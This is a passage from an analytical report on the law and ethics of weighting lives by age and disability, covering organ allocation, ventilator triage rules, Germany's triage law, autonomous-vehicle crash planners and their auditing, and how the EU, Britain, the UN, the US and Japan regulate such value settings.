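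Eidelson finds the reasoning weak. A patient who misses the top 20% because she is a year too old also barely differs from the patient who takes her place. The score may predict survival better than age does, but that improvement comes mostly from the other factors and does not justify the weight given to age. The age limit in the late fifties supports him. The formula's main advantage over a fixed age band is that good health can make up for age below that limit.

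Longer survival must also be one of the programme's aims. When HHS issued its general rules in 1979, it said that a medical school that rejected applicants aged 35 and over because they would practise for fewer years could not rely on the exception, which does not cover "broad notions of efficiency or cost-benefit analysis". Eidelson thinks the kidney network has a better argument, because its own regulations require it to seek "the best use of donated organs" and avoid wasting them. The committee told its board that longevity matching "sustains legal scrutiny", according to slides in OPTN's *Kidney Committee Update*, but no court appears to have decided the point. Eidelson found only 18 reported cases under the act, most of which had failed on preliminary grounds.

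The exceptions do not cover popular support. If a federally funded exchange adopted the survey weights from Freedman's study, it could not defend the older patient's weight of 0.070 by showing that it came from a survey of 289 people. The exchange would need medical evidence that age predicted something it had to know.

### Ventilator plans in the pandemic

In March 2020, as American hospitals prepared for ventilator shortages, disability groups complained to HHS about state plans for choosing among patients. On 28 March, the HHS civil rights office warned hospitals not to give disabled or older people the lowest priority, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *HHS-OCR Complaint of Alabama Disabilities Advocacy Program* recounts.

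HHS (2020) was concerned that hospitals following Alabama's 2010 plan might deny someone a ventilator "simply because an individual has an intellectual disability". It also objected to "blunt age categorizations" that could automatically exclude older people without anyone examining them. Alabama had already issued new guidelines, but some state websites still linked to the old plan. The state removed the links, confirmed that the plan was no longer in effect and promised not to adopt similar provisions, according to JD Supra's *HHS OCR Announces Resolution of First COVID-19 Civil-Rights Investigations*.

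Pennsylvania also agreed to revise its plan, in a settlement that HHS announced on 16 April. Revenue Cycle Advisor's *OCR resolves complaint with Tennessee following revision to crisis standards of care* (2020) reports that the complaint against Tennessee concerned a list of disqualifying conditions, including dementia, traumatic brain injury and metastatic cancer. Such a list treats these diagnoses alike, even though metastatic cancer can shorten a patient's life considerably and a stable brain injury may have little effect on recovery from pneumonia.

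A numerical score can also disadvantage disabled patients, though less visibly. Many triage plans used the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which adds up points for failing organs. One part tests whether the patient can speak and move on request, so a patient who has never been able to speak may look closer to death than she is. Advocates also feared that triage teams would add points for disability because they assumed disabled people had a poor quality of life (JD Supra, 2020).

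HHS's *OCR Resolves Complaint with Utah After it Revised Crisis Standards of Care* (2020) announced Utah's August settlement of a case about both age and disability. Utah's revised guidelines replaced long-term life expectancy as a criterion with the patient's chance of surviving the immediate illness. The Arc, a disability organisation, said the agreement set a national precedent. It did so for the regulator's approach, but these were negotiated settlements, and other states could have contested the same demands in court.

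### The ban on discounting disabled lives

Four years later HHS wrote part of this approach into a binding rule, *Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities* (2024), which took effect on 8 July 2024. The rule updated the regulations under Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, which prohibits disability discrimination by anyone who receives federal money.

One provision targets measures such as the quality-adjusted life-year, which health economists use to compare treatments. A year in full health counts as 1, and a year with a disability may count as, say, 0.7. A drug that adds ten years of life would then score 10 for a patient without a disability and 7 for a patient with one. An insurer that pays only for treatments scoring at least 8 would cover the drug for the first patient but not the second.

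*Value assessment methods* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024) prohibits recipients of federal funding from denying disabled people care, or giving them poorer access to it, by using a measure that values their extra years of life less because they are disabled. Congress had already restricted such measures in Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older and some disabled people, through a clause of the Affordable Care Act. AAHD (2023), a disability organisation, cited that clause in support of the new rule.

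The wording covers the value of the added years but does not forbid estimating how many there will be. If a patient's condition meant the drug would give her seven years instead of ten, a score of 7 would not discount the value of those years. Other parts of Section 504 would still apply, and according to ACL's *Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973 Final Rule*, a government summary, the rule also bars treatment decisions based on stereotypes about disabled people. The provision does not protect older patients, whose scores are low because they have fewer years left.

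Texas and 16 other states challenged the 2024 rule in federal court that September, mainly over provisions other than the ban on discounting. The ban was still in the federal regulations, unchanged, in late April 2025.

### Germany's triage law

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court addressed a similar problem under constitutional law in December 2021, when it ruled on a complaint by disabled people who feared that doctors would pass them over if intensive care ran short. Medical guidelines treated frailty and other illnesses as signs of a poor outlook, and the judges saw a risk that doctors would equate disability with a low chance of survival. They held that parliament had failed to protect disabled people from this risk and had therefore violated the Basic Law's ban on disadvantaging people because of disability. The court did not object to choosing patients by their chance of surviving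 the current illness.

Parliament responded in December 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act. If an infectious disease caused a shortage of intensive care, doctors could consider only a patient's current and short-term chance of survival, not disability, age, frailty, quality of life or long-term life expectancy as such. They could consider another illness only if it significantly reduced the patient's short-term chance of survival. The American kidney score would have failed this test because it ranks people by how long they are likely to live.

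Doctors challenged the statute, and the court declared it void on 23 September 2025. The official notice, Bundesgesetzblatt's *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), and the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025) both cite Article 12(1) of the Basic Law, which protects the freedom to practise an occupation. As the law firm Heuking explains in *Federal Constitutional Court overturns triage regulation of the Infection Protection Act* (2025), the federal parliament had no power to enact this restriction on doctors, though the constitution may in principle permit such a restriction. The judges did not hold that doctors must be free to use age or disability.

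That leaves the matter to the 16 states. In *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), Germany's federal and state disability commissioners called on the states to agree on uniform rules at once and stressed that the court had not examined the substance of section 5c. Disabled patients still have a constitutional right to protection under the 2021 ruling, but they have lost the federal statute that provided it.

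### Predicting benefit or ranking worth

The distinction between benefit and worth applies well to Alabama's plan. An intellectual disability does not in itself make a ventilator less likely to work, so excluding people because of it treats their survival as less important. Heart disease, by contrast, does affect how long a transplant patient will live, and a score that uses age to estimate survival is at least a prediction of benefit.

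It works less well once regulators have to define a benefit. Suppose two patients each have an 80% chance of surviving with the only available ventilator. One is 30 and would live another 50 years, and the other is 75 and would live another 10. They are tied on short-term survival, but the younger patient leads by 40 to 8 on expected life-years. Better medical records would not close that gap, because most of it comes from age itself. Utah's revised guidelines and section 5c would treat these patients equally, while the kidney score follows the life-years approach for the best kidneys.

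Eidelson accepts that the kidney plan does not rank older people as less worthy. It is based only on the assumption that saving a younger person saves more life. But he calls the difference between a person's worth and the worth of saving her life "very thin indeed", and thinks the public may not see it. In two economic analyses in 2002, the US Environmental Protection Agency valued the life of a person over 70 at about two-fifths less than the standard amount. Older people came to one of the agency's meetings wearing price tags that read "Seniors on Sale, 37% Off".

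A trait may be removed from a formula even if it predicts outcomes accurately. The 2012 index of donor kidney quality rated kidneys from Black donors as riskier, based on the results of nearly 70,000 transplants. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network removed race from the index in 2024.

The kidney network could defend a score that counted patients' remaining years of life by citing a regulation that required it to make the best use of scarce organs. A robotaxi company that gave less weight to the risk to people over 70 could also say it was counting remaining years, but no comparable rule requires a carmaker to save as many years of life as possible.

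## Building and testing a setting that complies

An engineer must turn Germany's ban on weighting lives by personal characteristics into a calculation before a planner can apply it. In a 2025 book on crash dilemmas, Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair write that regulation "needs to talk to code". In his review, *Enter Technico*, Hölzer (2025) agrees but finds that the book leaves most of the engineering unexplained.

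### Weights and constraints

A penalty weight discourages forbidden conduct without ruling it out. Suppose a law forbids cars to drive onto the pavement, and engineers add a penalty of 0.5 to the expected harm of every path that does so. The car takes the path with the lowest total. If one person is in the road, the expected harm is 0.3 for staying on the road and 0.1 for the pavement path. The penalty raises the pavement total to 0.6, so the car stays on the road. If four people are in the road, the expected harm of staying on it is 1.2, so the car drives onto the pavement. A higher penalty would only raise the number of people at which the car breaks the law.

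A constraint removes the path before the planner compares any costs:

minimise C(u) subject to g(u) ≤ L

C(u) is the cost of path u, g(u) is the quantity the law limits, and L is the limit. For example, g(u) could be the distance the car travels on the pavement, and L could be zero. The car would then stay on the road however many people were in the way.

When every path breaks some limit, the car still has to take one, so engineers need to decide which limit it should break first. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) describes an earlier planner that ranks road users and reduces their collision risks in that order. Applied strictly, such a ranking favors the top group more than any weight could. If pedestrians come first, cutting a pedestrian's risk by a tenth of a percentage point justifies any increase in the passenger's.

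The German ban avoids this problem because it restricts the reasons for a choice and not the result. Even in the worst emergency, the car can choose a path without considering anyone's age. An engineer could write the ban as a condition:

u\*(s, a) = u\*(s, a′)

Here u\* is the path the car chooses, s is everything else about the scene, and a and a′ are two values of the forbidden trait. Any age weight, even a mild one, violates this condition, because a weight of 0.99 would still decide a near tie, just as tiny differences between weights decided who received a kidney in Freedman's simulated exchange.

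### The Munich planner, step by step

Geisslinger and colleagues published a planner that scores candidate paths and follows the one with the lowest score, using both weights and a constraint. A neural network predicts each road user's most likely movement and how uncertain that prediction is, and the software uses this to calculate the probability of collision at every moment of every path. It multiplies this probability by the estimated harm at each moment and takes the highest result as that person's risk, because adding the results together would count the same collision many times.

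The software then sorts the paths into its four classes: physically impossible, certain to collide as planned, above the maximum acceptable risk, and valid. It chooses only from the best class that contains a path, so the risk limit stops applying when no path is valid. It weighs comfort and progress alongside risk when choosing among valid paths, but considers only risk in the lower classes.

The harm model uses this formula:

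H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Δv is the change in speed that the crash causes, and c_area depends on which part of the vehicle is struck. The researchers fitted all the coefficients to crash records. H is the estimated probability of at least a "serious" injury, level 3 on a standard medical scale. The model leaves out age, gender and measures of quality of life. The designers also declined to decide whether death is worse than a lifelong disability.

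The risk part of the cost function is

J = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

where each w is a weight and the terms are as follows.

| Term | What it measures |
|---|---|
| J_B | Average risk across all road users |
| J_E | Average difference in risk between any two of them |
| J_M | The worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power of at least 1 |
| J_R | The risks of people responsible for the danger, each multiplied by a share r from 0 to just below 1 |

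These terms can conflict. Suppose one path gives a pedestrian a 10% risk and the passenger 2%, while another gives both of them 10%. If w_B and w_E are both 1 and the other terms are equal, these two terms add up to 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.14 for the first path and 0.10 + 0 = 0.10 for the second. The planner chooses the lower total, so it takes the second path, which raises the passenger's risk without lowering the pedestrian's. That is hard to reconcile with the German requirement to reduce harm, and an injured passenger could propose a lower w_E as a safer alternative design. Tolksdorf and colleagues cite a published criticism that some of the planner's principles may directly oppose each other.

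The responsibility term, J_R, needs even more care. Geisslinger and colleagues give it in their preprints as a plain sum, although J_B is an average. In a scene with four people, J_B counts a quarter of each person's risk. If one of them has an r of 0.5, J_R subtracts half of her risk, so the planner is rewarded for endangering her. The designers say the planner should never try to do this, so J_R must also be divided by the number of road users. A regulator who read only the description of the principle would miss the error.

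Responsibility in this planner covers more than breaking traffic rules. The planner also assigns a small share to drivers of heavy vehicles, simply because of the danger they bring to the road, and to drivers who could still avoid a rear-end collision. In *Who Should Bear the Risk When Self-Driving Vehicles Crash?*, Kauppinen makes the moral case for considering responsibility. In his example, three students race home from a party and jump over a wall into the path of a truck, whose driver can avoid them only by steering at a man on the footpath. Kauppinen argues that the driver should not do so, because the students, not the man, created the danger.

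He also thinks humans judge responsibility better than software does, which gives some reason to restrict self-driving cars where they meet many people. Geisslinger's team partly agrees, acknowledging that its planner cannot distinguish a careless pedestrian from one running for her life.

The team tested the ethical planner against a selfish one and a standard one that ignored risk. It compared the 100 highest risks for each group, since most risks in the 2,000 scenarios were close to zero. Risk fell for everyone when the planner explicitly considered it. With the ethical planner, cyclists and pedestrians still faced more risk than the car's occupants because collisions hurt them more. The team did not test the responsibility principle, the part of the planner with the least certain legal status, because the simulated traffic did not react to the car.

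Tolksdorf and colleagues object that the planner calculates every risk from the car's own point of view. A car overtaking in another driver's blind spot may have its path planned exactly, but the other driver doesn't know that path. They also say that the planner ignores differences in severity. That criticism seems unfair, because the planner's harm model calculates injury separately for each party. TUM (2023), the university where Geisslinger's team works, announced that tests on a research vehicle called EDGAR would follow the simulations.

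### Two pedestrians of different ages

A harm model that ignores age leaves out a large difference in risk between pedestrians. Tefft (2011), in *Impact Speed and a Pedestrian's Risk of Severe Injury or Death*, analysed 422 American pedestrians struck between 1994 and 1998. A 70-year-old hit at 25 miles an hour faced about the same risk of severe injury or death as a 30-year-old hit at 35. KFF Health News' *Why Older Pedestrians Fare Worse in Car Crashes* also reports that the national death rate for pedestrians aged 70 and over stayed above the average for all ages from about 2008 to 2024 and did not improve.

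Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, used 202 more recent crashes to produce a formula that a planner could apply. The probability of a serious or fatal injury is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

z = −0.460 + 0.091s + 0.039b − 0.119m + 0.029a + 0.002sb

Here s is the impact speed minus 42.79 km/h, b is the height of the bonnet's front edge minus 85.25 cm, and a is the pedestrian's age minus 42.42 years. The subtracted values are the sample averages. The variable for sex, m, is 0.41 for a man and −0.59 for a woman, but the study found no meaningful difference between men and women.

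For a woman hit at 50 km/h (31 miles an hour) by a car with a typical bonnet height of 75 cm, the formula gives a 34% chance of serious or fatal injury at age 30, 43% at the average age of 42, and 69% at age 80. The study excluded children under 16, so the formula cannot be used to estimate how fragile a child is. The study's evidence that age matters is also stronger for serious injuries than for deaths alone.

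Suppose a car can go straight towards the 80-year-old or steer towards the 30-year-old. The collision probabilities are invented, and the injury figures come from the formula.

| | Straight: 80-year-old | Steer: 30-year-old |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a collision | 20% | 25% |
| Chance of serious injury if hit, ignoring age | 43% | 43% |
| **Risk, ignoring age** | **8.6%** | **10.8%** |
| Chance of serious injury if hit, using age | 69% | 34% |
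| **Risk, using age** | **13.8%** | **8.6%** |

A planner that ignores age treats the women as equally fragile and goes straight, because a collision is less likely that way. A planner that uses age steers towards the younger woman, although it gives both women a weight of 1. Over 1,000 such emergencies, the first planner would seriously injure or kill about 138 people and the second about 86.

Most Moral Machine visitors wanted the opposite. A designer who used the accurate harm model but wanted to follow their preference would have to multiply the older woman's risk by less than 0.62 to make the car go straight again.

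German law does not settle whether the second planner's estimate of frailty counts as a forbidden weight. Such an estimate can have the same effect on the car's path as a weight, but unlike a weight, it can be proved wrong by crash records. A manufacturer could defend an age term fitted only to injury data. Anything it added beyond what the data supported would be a weight, even if the manufacturer called it an estimate.

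A regulator might still reject the planner, because it fails the condition u\*(s, a) = u\*(s, a′). If the two women swapped ages, the car would take the other path. The 30-year-old could fairly complain that the car hit her because of her age, even though nobody had decided that her life mattered less.

American law has no comparable ban for private cars, and under the risk-utility test the older woman's family would have a reason to propose the second planner as the safer design. The manufacturer's best answer would be Hölzer's practical point that current systems cannot reliably detect age, or even always count the people in front of them.

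However, a planner that ignores age still has to assume some level of frailty, so it isn't neutral. Suppose the car can either go straight and endanger the 80-year-old or swerve and give its passenger a 10% risk of serious injury. A planner that assumes average frailty estimates the pedestrian's risk at 8.6% and goes straight. One that assumes everyone is as frail as an 80-year-old estimates it at 13.8% and swerves. It would also swerve for the 30-year-old, whose real risk is only 6.9%. A manufacturer could protect frail pedestrians this way without using anyone's age, but its cars would sometimes expose passengers to a larger risk to spare pedestrians a smaller one.

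### Changing one trait and replaying the scene

An auditor can test the condition by changing one trait of one person in a recorded scene, rerunning the planner and comparing the two paths. Researchers have long tested employers in a similar way. In an experiment published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements with invented résumés. Those with white-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks than similar ones with Black-sounding names.

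Software is easier to test than an employer because the auditor can repeat the same situation. Suppose an auditor swaps the ages of two pedestrians in 10,000 scenes and the car changes its path in 120 of them. If these changes were random noise, about 60 would favour the younger person. If 100 do, the planner favours younger people. The auditor should also measure the gap the car leaves, since a planner might pass ten centimetres closer to older people without choosing a different path.

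The test result depends on what the auditor changes. If the software labels pedestrians by age, editing the label tests only the parts of the software that use it. A network that drives from camera images may respond to grey hair or a stoop without having such a label. The auditor then has to alter the image and check that the edit hasn't also changed the person's height or clothing.

Removing a trait such as age from a learned model's data can leave most of the preference based on it in place. Suppose engineers fit a model to survey answers that give people over 70 a weight of 0.6 and everyone else a weight of 1. They then remove age from the data but keep walking speed. If 70% of slow walkers are over 70, the best estimate for a slow walker is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.72. If 10% of fast walkers are over 70, the estimate for a fast walker is 0.96. The model now discounts slow walkers, including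 a 30-year-old on crutches whom the survey answers did not disadvantage. An audit that changed only the age label would miss this because the model no longer uses age.

One remedy is to keep age in the data while fitting the model and neutralise it afterwards, a method the economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed for statistical profiling in 2011. In this example, the model would attribute the whole discount to age and none of it to walking speed. The engineers would then set everyone's age to the same value when the model runs in the car, so slow and fast walkers would get equal weights. The method works less well if the survey answers also contain prejudice against slow walkers, because that prejudice would stay in the model.

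Developers cannot remove walking speed from the software, because the planner needs it to predict where a pedestrian will be in two seconds. In a planner with separate parts, an auditor can hold the predicted movement fixed and check whether walking speed affects anything else. A single network that turns images into steering has no such division, so the auditor has to compare its behaviour over many scenes.

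Unequal treatment can also begin before planning, when detectors miss children more often than adults. Hölzer traces such differences to sensors, training data and algorithms, and warns that they may stay hidden unless companies report results separately for groups such as people of different sizes or skin tones. For this reporting, a company needs labels for some of the traits its cars must ignore. Without those labels it can't compare results between groups, which is also the problem with the missing ages in Workday's records.

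### Braking as the default

Hölzer would avoid many of these choices by making the car brake in its lane unless a swerve is justified. He works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, although he wrote the article as a doctoral candidate in Hamburg. His main reason is that braking has fairly predictable effects, while a swerving car may encounter people it had not detected. A car that leaves the road may also roll over or hit an obstacle.

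He finds support in UN Regulation 157, which covers level 3 lane-keeping systems. It allows an evasive manoeuvre only if the manoeuvre:

- is at least as safe as braking for the occupants and other road users;
- does not cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path;
- does not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake unmanageably hard.

These are constraints, so saving more people does not justify violating them. Hölzer thinks the same reasoning applies to level 4 cars, because a level 3 car cannot usefully hand control back to its driver moments before a crash. He also reads the German statute as consistent with his rule. A duty to reduce harm can justify a swerve only if the car can predict the result well enough.

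Braking can help people of every age without the car having to identify them. A car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes hard over the last eight metres will hit a pedestrian at about 29 km/h. By Monfort and Mueller's formula, the lower speed reduces the chance of serious or fatal injury from 69% to 34% for an 80-year-old and from 34% to 11% for a 30-year-old.

Hölzer does not calculate how much harm his default of braking would cause. Suppose the car will hit the 80-year-old even if it brakes, while swerving would give a cyclist a 10% risk of serious injury. Over 100 such emergencies, cars that always brake would seriously injure or kill about 34 people, compared with 10 if they swerved. Better sensors would not prevent this extra harm if the rule stayed absolute. Hölzer's argument suggests the rule should not stay absolute, since he defends braking only until cars can manage the uncertainty.

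The default also leaves all the remaining risk with whoever is already in front of the car. Hölzer considers this fair when that person's unlawful behaviour caused the emergency, but the default treats a child who runs after a ball the same as an adult who ignores a red light. Hard braking can endanger people in the vehicles behind. The rule doesn't cover the car's speed before the emergency, which may matter more than anything the car does in the last eight metres.

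### Fewer deaths overall, more in one group

A car could pass every trait-swap test and still shift risk from one group to another through its speed and lane position. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), engineer Philip Koopman and law professor William Widen argue that low total risk is not enough to make such a car acceptable. They would define acceptable safety as meeting a set of constraints, including a limit on total risk.

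They imagine self-driving cars that halve total road deaths but double pedestrian deaths. In the table, fleet A is this case with invented numbers, and fleet B is an alternative.

| Deaths per year | Human drivers | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians | 200 | 400 | 200 |
| Everyone else | 800 | 100 | 400 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 | 600 |

Fleet A passes the test of positive risk balance, which requires only that the cars cause less harm overall than human drivers. Koopman and Widen report that Waymo and Cruise, another robotaxi company, relied mainly on this test when describing their safety to the public. The German ethics commission also proposed it, but with other restrictions, such as the ban on using personal characteristics. A rule that pedestrian deaths must not rise would exclude fleet A and allow fleet B, even though fleet B would result in 100 more deaths a year than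 fleet A.

That loss is easier to defend when fleet B exists. If the only alternative to fleet A is human drivers, the constraint results in 500 more deaths a year. Koopman and Widen are surely right that some stakeholders would find fleet A problematic, but they do not show that those stakeholders should prevail. Their argument is a better reason to make the company redesign the cars than to keep them off the road.

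American regulators already treat some rules as constraints. Koopman and Widen cite a recall of driving software that let cars roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles an hour. They think such software would probably remain unacceptable even if a study showed it prevented rear-end collisions and improved safety overall.

Constraints on groups are harder to apply because someone has to choose the groups. If a regulator checks 20 groups and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. Differences in exposure can also mislead. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents involving robotaxis, 11 of them around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. Koopman and Widen find this concerning but acknowledge that the district is one of the busiest in the country for emergency calls.

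A small fleet may kill too few people for anyone to see a pattern for years. Its operator could add up the risks that the planner calculates for each group on every trip, which would reveal a shift of risk towards cyclists or pedestrians much sooner. A harm model that ignored age would make the totals for older people too low, because it would record the 80-year-old's risk as 8.6% when it was 13.8%.

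## How countries regulate the choice, and what compliance protects

A fully automated car with EU approval is not allowed to weigh lives by age in an emergency, but no federal rule in the United States prohibits this. Britain is still drafting its principles. A UN regulation that could take effect in early 2027 will give many countries a common way to assess these cars. Compliance gives a manufacturer limited protection, because an injured person can usually still sue over a design that a regulator accepted.

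### The EU approval rule

The EU's ban is in Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which the European Commission (2022) adopted for vehicles that drive themselves without supervision. When a risk to human life is unavoidable whichever path the car takes, its system must not use "any weighting on the basis of personal characteristics of humans". The next clause forbids the car to put its occupants' lives ahead of the lives of people outside. The two clauses closely match Germany's ban on ranking lives by personal characteristics and its decree on occupants. Like the German rules, the regulation does not define personal characteristics or mention how many people are at risk on each path.

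Another clause, which may affect harm models, says the car's strategy for avoiding or softening a collision "should" take account of how vulnerable the road users are. A manufacturer whose harm model predicts worse injuries for an 80-year-old could cite this clause. An opponent would answer that the same annex uses "vulnerable road users" for whole groups, such as pedestrians and cyclists, and that the ban is mandatory while this clause is not. A manufacturer would face less legal risk by giving every pedestrian the same extra caution.

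National approval authorities, or technical services working for them, check compliance. The manufacturer must give them an outline of the software, and they may test any requirement. However, none of the regulation's minimum test scenarios makes the car choose between two people. At speeds up to 60 km/h, for example, the car must avoid a pedestrian who crosses slowly in plain view. If something hid the pedestrian, the car must cut its impact speed by at least 20 km/h. A car with an age weight of 0.8 could pass both tests. To find the weight, an authority would have to add its own test, such as replaying a scene with two people's ages swapped.

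The regulation also suggests an overall safety benchmark of one death per ten million hours of operation. For 10,000 cars that each run 12 hours a day, this allows about four deaths a year. The benchmark counts all deaths equally, whether the victims are pedestrians or passengers.

In March 2026 the European Commission (2026) revised the testing rules and added requirements for automated parking, but it kept the annex that contains the ban as the standard for approval. Manufacturers can still be sued after approval, because the EU's compliance defence covers only defects that the law required.

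### Sharing out risk before the emergency

Two years before the regulation, an expert group proposed a different approach in the European Commission's *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*. The group treated a dilemma as an extreme case of ordinary risk management. It would accept whatever the car did in a dilemma if the car had shared risk fairly throughout the events leading to the crash and no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma.

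They would judge fairness by comparing each group's share of the harm with its share of the time spent on the road. Suppose cyclists account for 5% of the hours and 15% of the deaths. Regulators could then require manufacturers to show that their cars reduce this ratio, perhaps by slowing near cyclists or leaving them more room. The experts attached the conditions that the car must be able to recognise the group reliably and that total harm to other groups must not rise above its present level.

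The experts described this as correcting an existing inequality and denied that it meant valuing cyclists' safety more highly. The two are hard to tell apart in a planner, because an engineer could produce the wider gap by raising the weight on a cyclist's risk.

They would also allow extra caution around young children and wheelchair users, which means using age and disability in ordinary driving. The later regulation permits this until a risk to life becomes unavoidable, at which point the car must stop using those traits. But the experts doubted that anyone could identify the exact moment when risk management turns into a dilemma. A manufacturer could give the car a separate emergency planner that receives no information about age or disability, but would still have to decide when that planner takes over.

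### Britain's draft principles

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 leaves the value setting to the manufacturer and tests the resulting driving. The transport secretary can authorise a car only if it can drive itself "safely and legally", and must have particular regard to a statement of safety principles when deciding. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) contains ten draft principles, none of which expressly bans weights based on traits. The closest is the sixth, under which cars should make the roads safer for all while avoiding "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".

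Koopman and Widen's imaginary fleet, which halved total deaths but doubled pedestrian deaths, would fail this principle. A robotaxi company that gave people over 70 a weight of 0.8 might pass. If its cars cut deaths by 80% among younger pedestrians and by 60% among older ones, neither group's risk would have increased, even though the company had divided the benefit unequally. Under the seventh principle, cars should be considerate around children, older adults and disabled people, which gives a regulator a better reason to refuse authorisation.

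The department decided against a numerical safety target, partly because early British fleets will be too small to produce statistically significant results. It also left explainability out of the principles, to deal with it elsewhere in the rules, so the principles alone would not require a manufacturer to explain its weights.

The consultation closed on 9 September 2026 (CMS, *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, 2026). The government expects the full framework by late 2027 (Transport Committee, *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses*, 2026).

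Under a 2018 British act, the insurer of a self-driving car compensates an injured pedestrian without proof of a defect, so the pedestrian will rarely need to know the car's weights. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Any argument over the weights is therefore likely to be between the two companies.

### The UN regulation

In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, in two versions. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. A parallel text is for countries under a separate treaty, including the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to take effect in about a month. However, the treaty notice from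 the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object to Regulation 185, which will then take effect unless more than a fifth of them object.

The rules rely more on a manufacturer's safety management and on monitoring after sale than on pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The manufacturer must also present a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the car poses no unreasonable risk.

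In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley quotes the draft's requirement that, when a car cannot avoid a crash, the system "shall aim to mitigate its severity". A planner that minimises total harm would comply, but a manufacturer that favoured passengers could also claim to comply, because the requirement does not specify whose injuries matter. None of the general driving requirements that Sidley quotes mentions personal characteristics.

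The experts have not finished deciding who counts as a road user. In May, a representative of the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals. Some experts asked whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question to a later meeting.

The EU may have to work out how its own ban fits with Regulation 185. Countries that apply a UN regulation normally accept approvals other members issue under it, so a car approved in Japan could in principle reach EU buyers without an EU authority checking it for weights based on traits.

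### The United States

In its first policy on automated vehicles, published in September 2016, NHTSA asked manufacturers to address ethical considerations. The agency observed that a car might be able to protect one person only by endangering another. It wanted companies to make such judgments consciously and openly, with input from regulators, passengers and vulnerable road users. A year later, under a new administration, NHTSA dropped the topic from its guidance. Both documents were voluntary, so dropping it did not change manufacturers' legal duties.

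No federal standard for automated driving has replaced that request. Sidley notes that federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective. A general duty to value everyone equally would not meet that requirement, though a trait-swap test might.

The UN text does not fill the gap either. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that member countries are expected to start incorporating such rules into national law, and must give written reasons if they decide they cannot. Sidley thinks the United States "almost certainly will not" incorporate the UN text.

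In February 2026, Representative Bob Latta introduced the SELF DRIVE Act, H.R. 7390. It would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and is meant to replace differing state rules with a clearer federal framework. The bill lapses if Congress does not pass it before its term ends in early January 2027. As long as no federal standard covers value settings, a state can ban age weights.

### Japanese guidelines that count lives

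The most direct answers are in the *Guidelines for the Disciplined Deployment of Level 4 Automated Driving Vehicles*, published in March 2026 by the International Association of Traffic and Safety Sciences, a private foundation in Japan. The panel that wrote them included lawyers, doctors and Honda engineers, and two officials from the National Police Agency attended as observers. The guidelines are not binding, and the panel accepts that whether someone has committed a crime can be decided only under criminal law.

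The panel would have a car kill one person if the alternative is to kill two or more, and would not punish the people who built it. The choice must not depend on anyone's age, sex, income or social status, but it does depend on whether someone took a risk. If a pedestrian dashes into the road, the car may hit him instead of swerving into someone on the pavement or endangering its passenger. The panel considers it highly irresponsible to program a car to take no action in a dilemma. Even when the choice was lawful, the victim's family would receive compensation from money the companies had set aside in advance.

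These rules can conflict. Suppose two people run into the road and one person is on the pavement. Counting lives favours swerving onto the pavement, while the rule about risk-taking favours staying on the road. The panel expects cars to mount the pavement very rarely, which suggests that risk-taking would matter more than the number of lives, but it does not specify how much less protection risk-takers should get.

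People outside the car must receive at least as much protection as its occupants. The panel imagines two manufacturers whose cars kill the same number of people. Company A's cars kill 10 occupants and 84 others, and Company B's kill 1 occupant and 93 others. Buyers may prefer Company B, but the panel thinks it would be wrong for the state to recommend its cars on the ground that occupants come first.

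The guidelines also differ from Japanese survey answers, which showed the weakest preference for saving more lives in the Moral Machine ranking. A car tuned to those answers could therefore steer differently from one built to the guidelines in the same situation.

China is writing a binding regulation. Its representative told a UN working party in January 2026 that the regulation builds on the UN draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

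| Rules in late 2026 | Who fixes the setting? | Are traits banned? | May numbers count? | May occupants come first? | Who checks? | What follows for liability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU regulation | Manufacturer, within the ban | Yes, when a risk to life is unavoidable | Not addressed | No | National approval authorities | Approval does not prevent claims |
| Britain (draft principles) | Manufacturer | Not expressly | Not addressed | Not addressed directly | Transport secretary | Insurer pays first and can claim from the manufacturer |
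| US federal rules | Manufacturer | No | Not addressed | Not addressed | Manufacturer certifies; NHTSA can order a recall | State law applies unless preempted |
| UN rules | Manufacturer, supported by a safety case | Not in the requirements Sidley quotes | Not in those requirements | Not in those requirements | Each country's authorities | Left to national law |
| Japanese guidelines (not binding) | Manufacturer, following the guidelines | Yes, but risk-taking counts | Yes | No | Nobody | No punishment, but compensation is due |

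### When a federal standard defeats a state claim

Two Supreme Court decisions largely determine when an American manufacturer can use a federal vehicle standard to defeat a state-law claim. The federal vehicle-safety act preserves such claims even against companies that meet every standard. But the Court has held that a claim fails if it conflicts with a standard.

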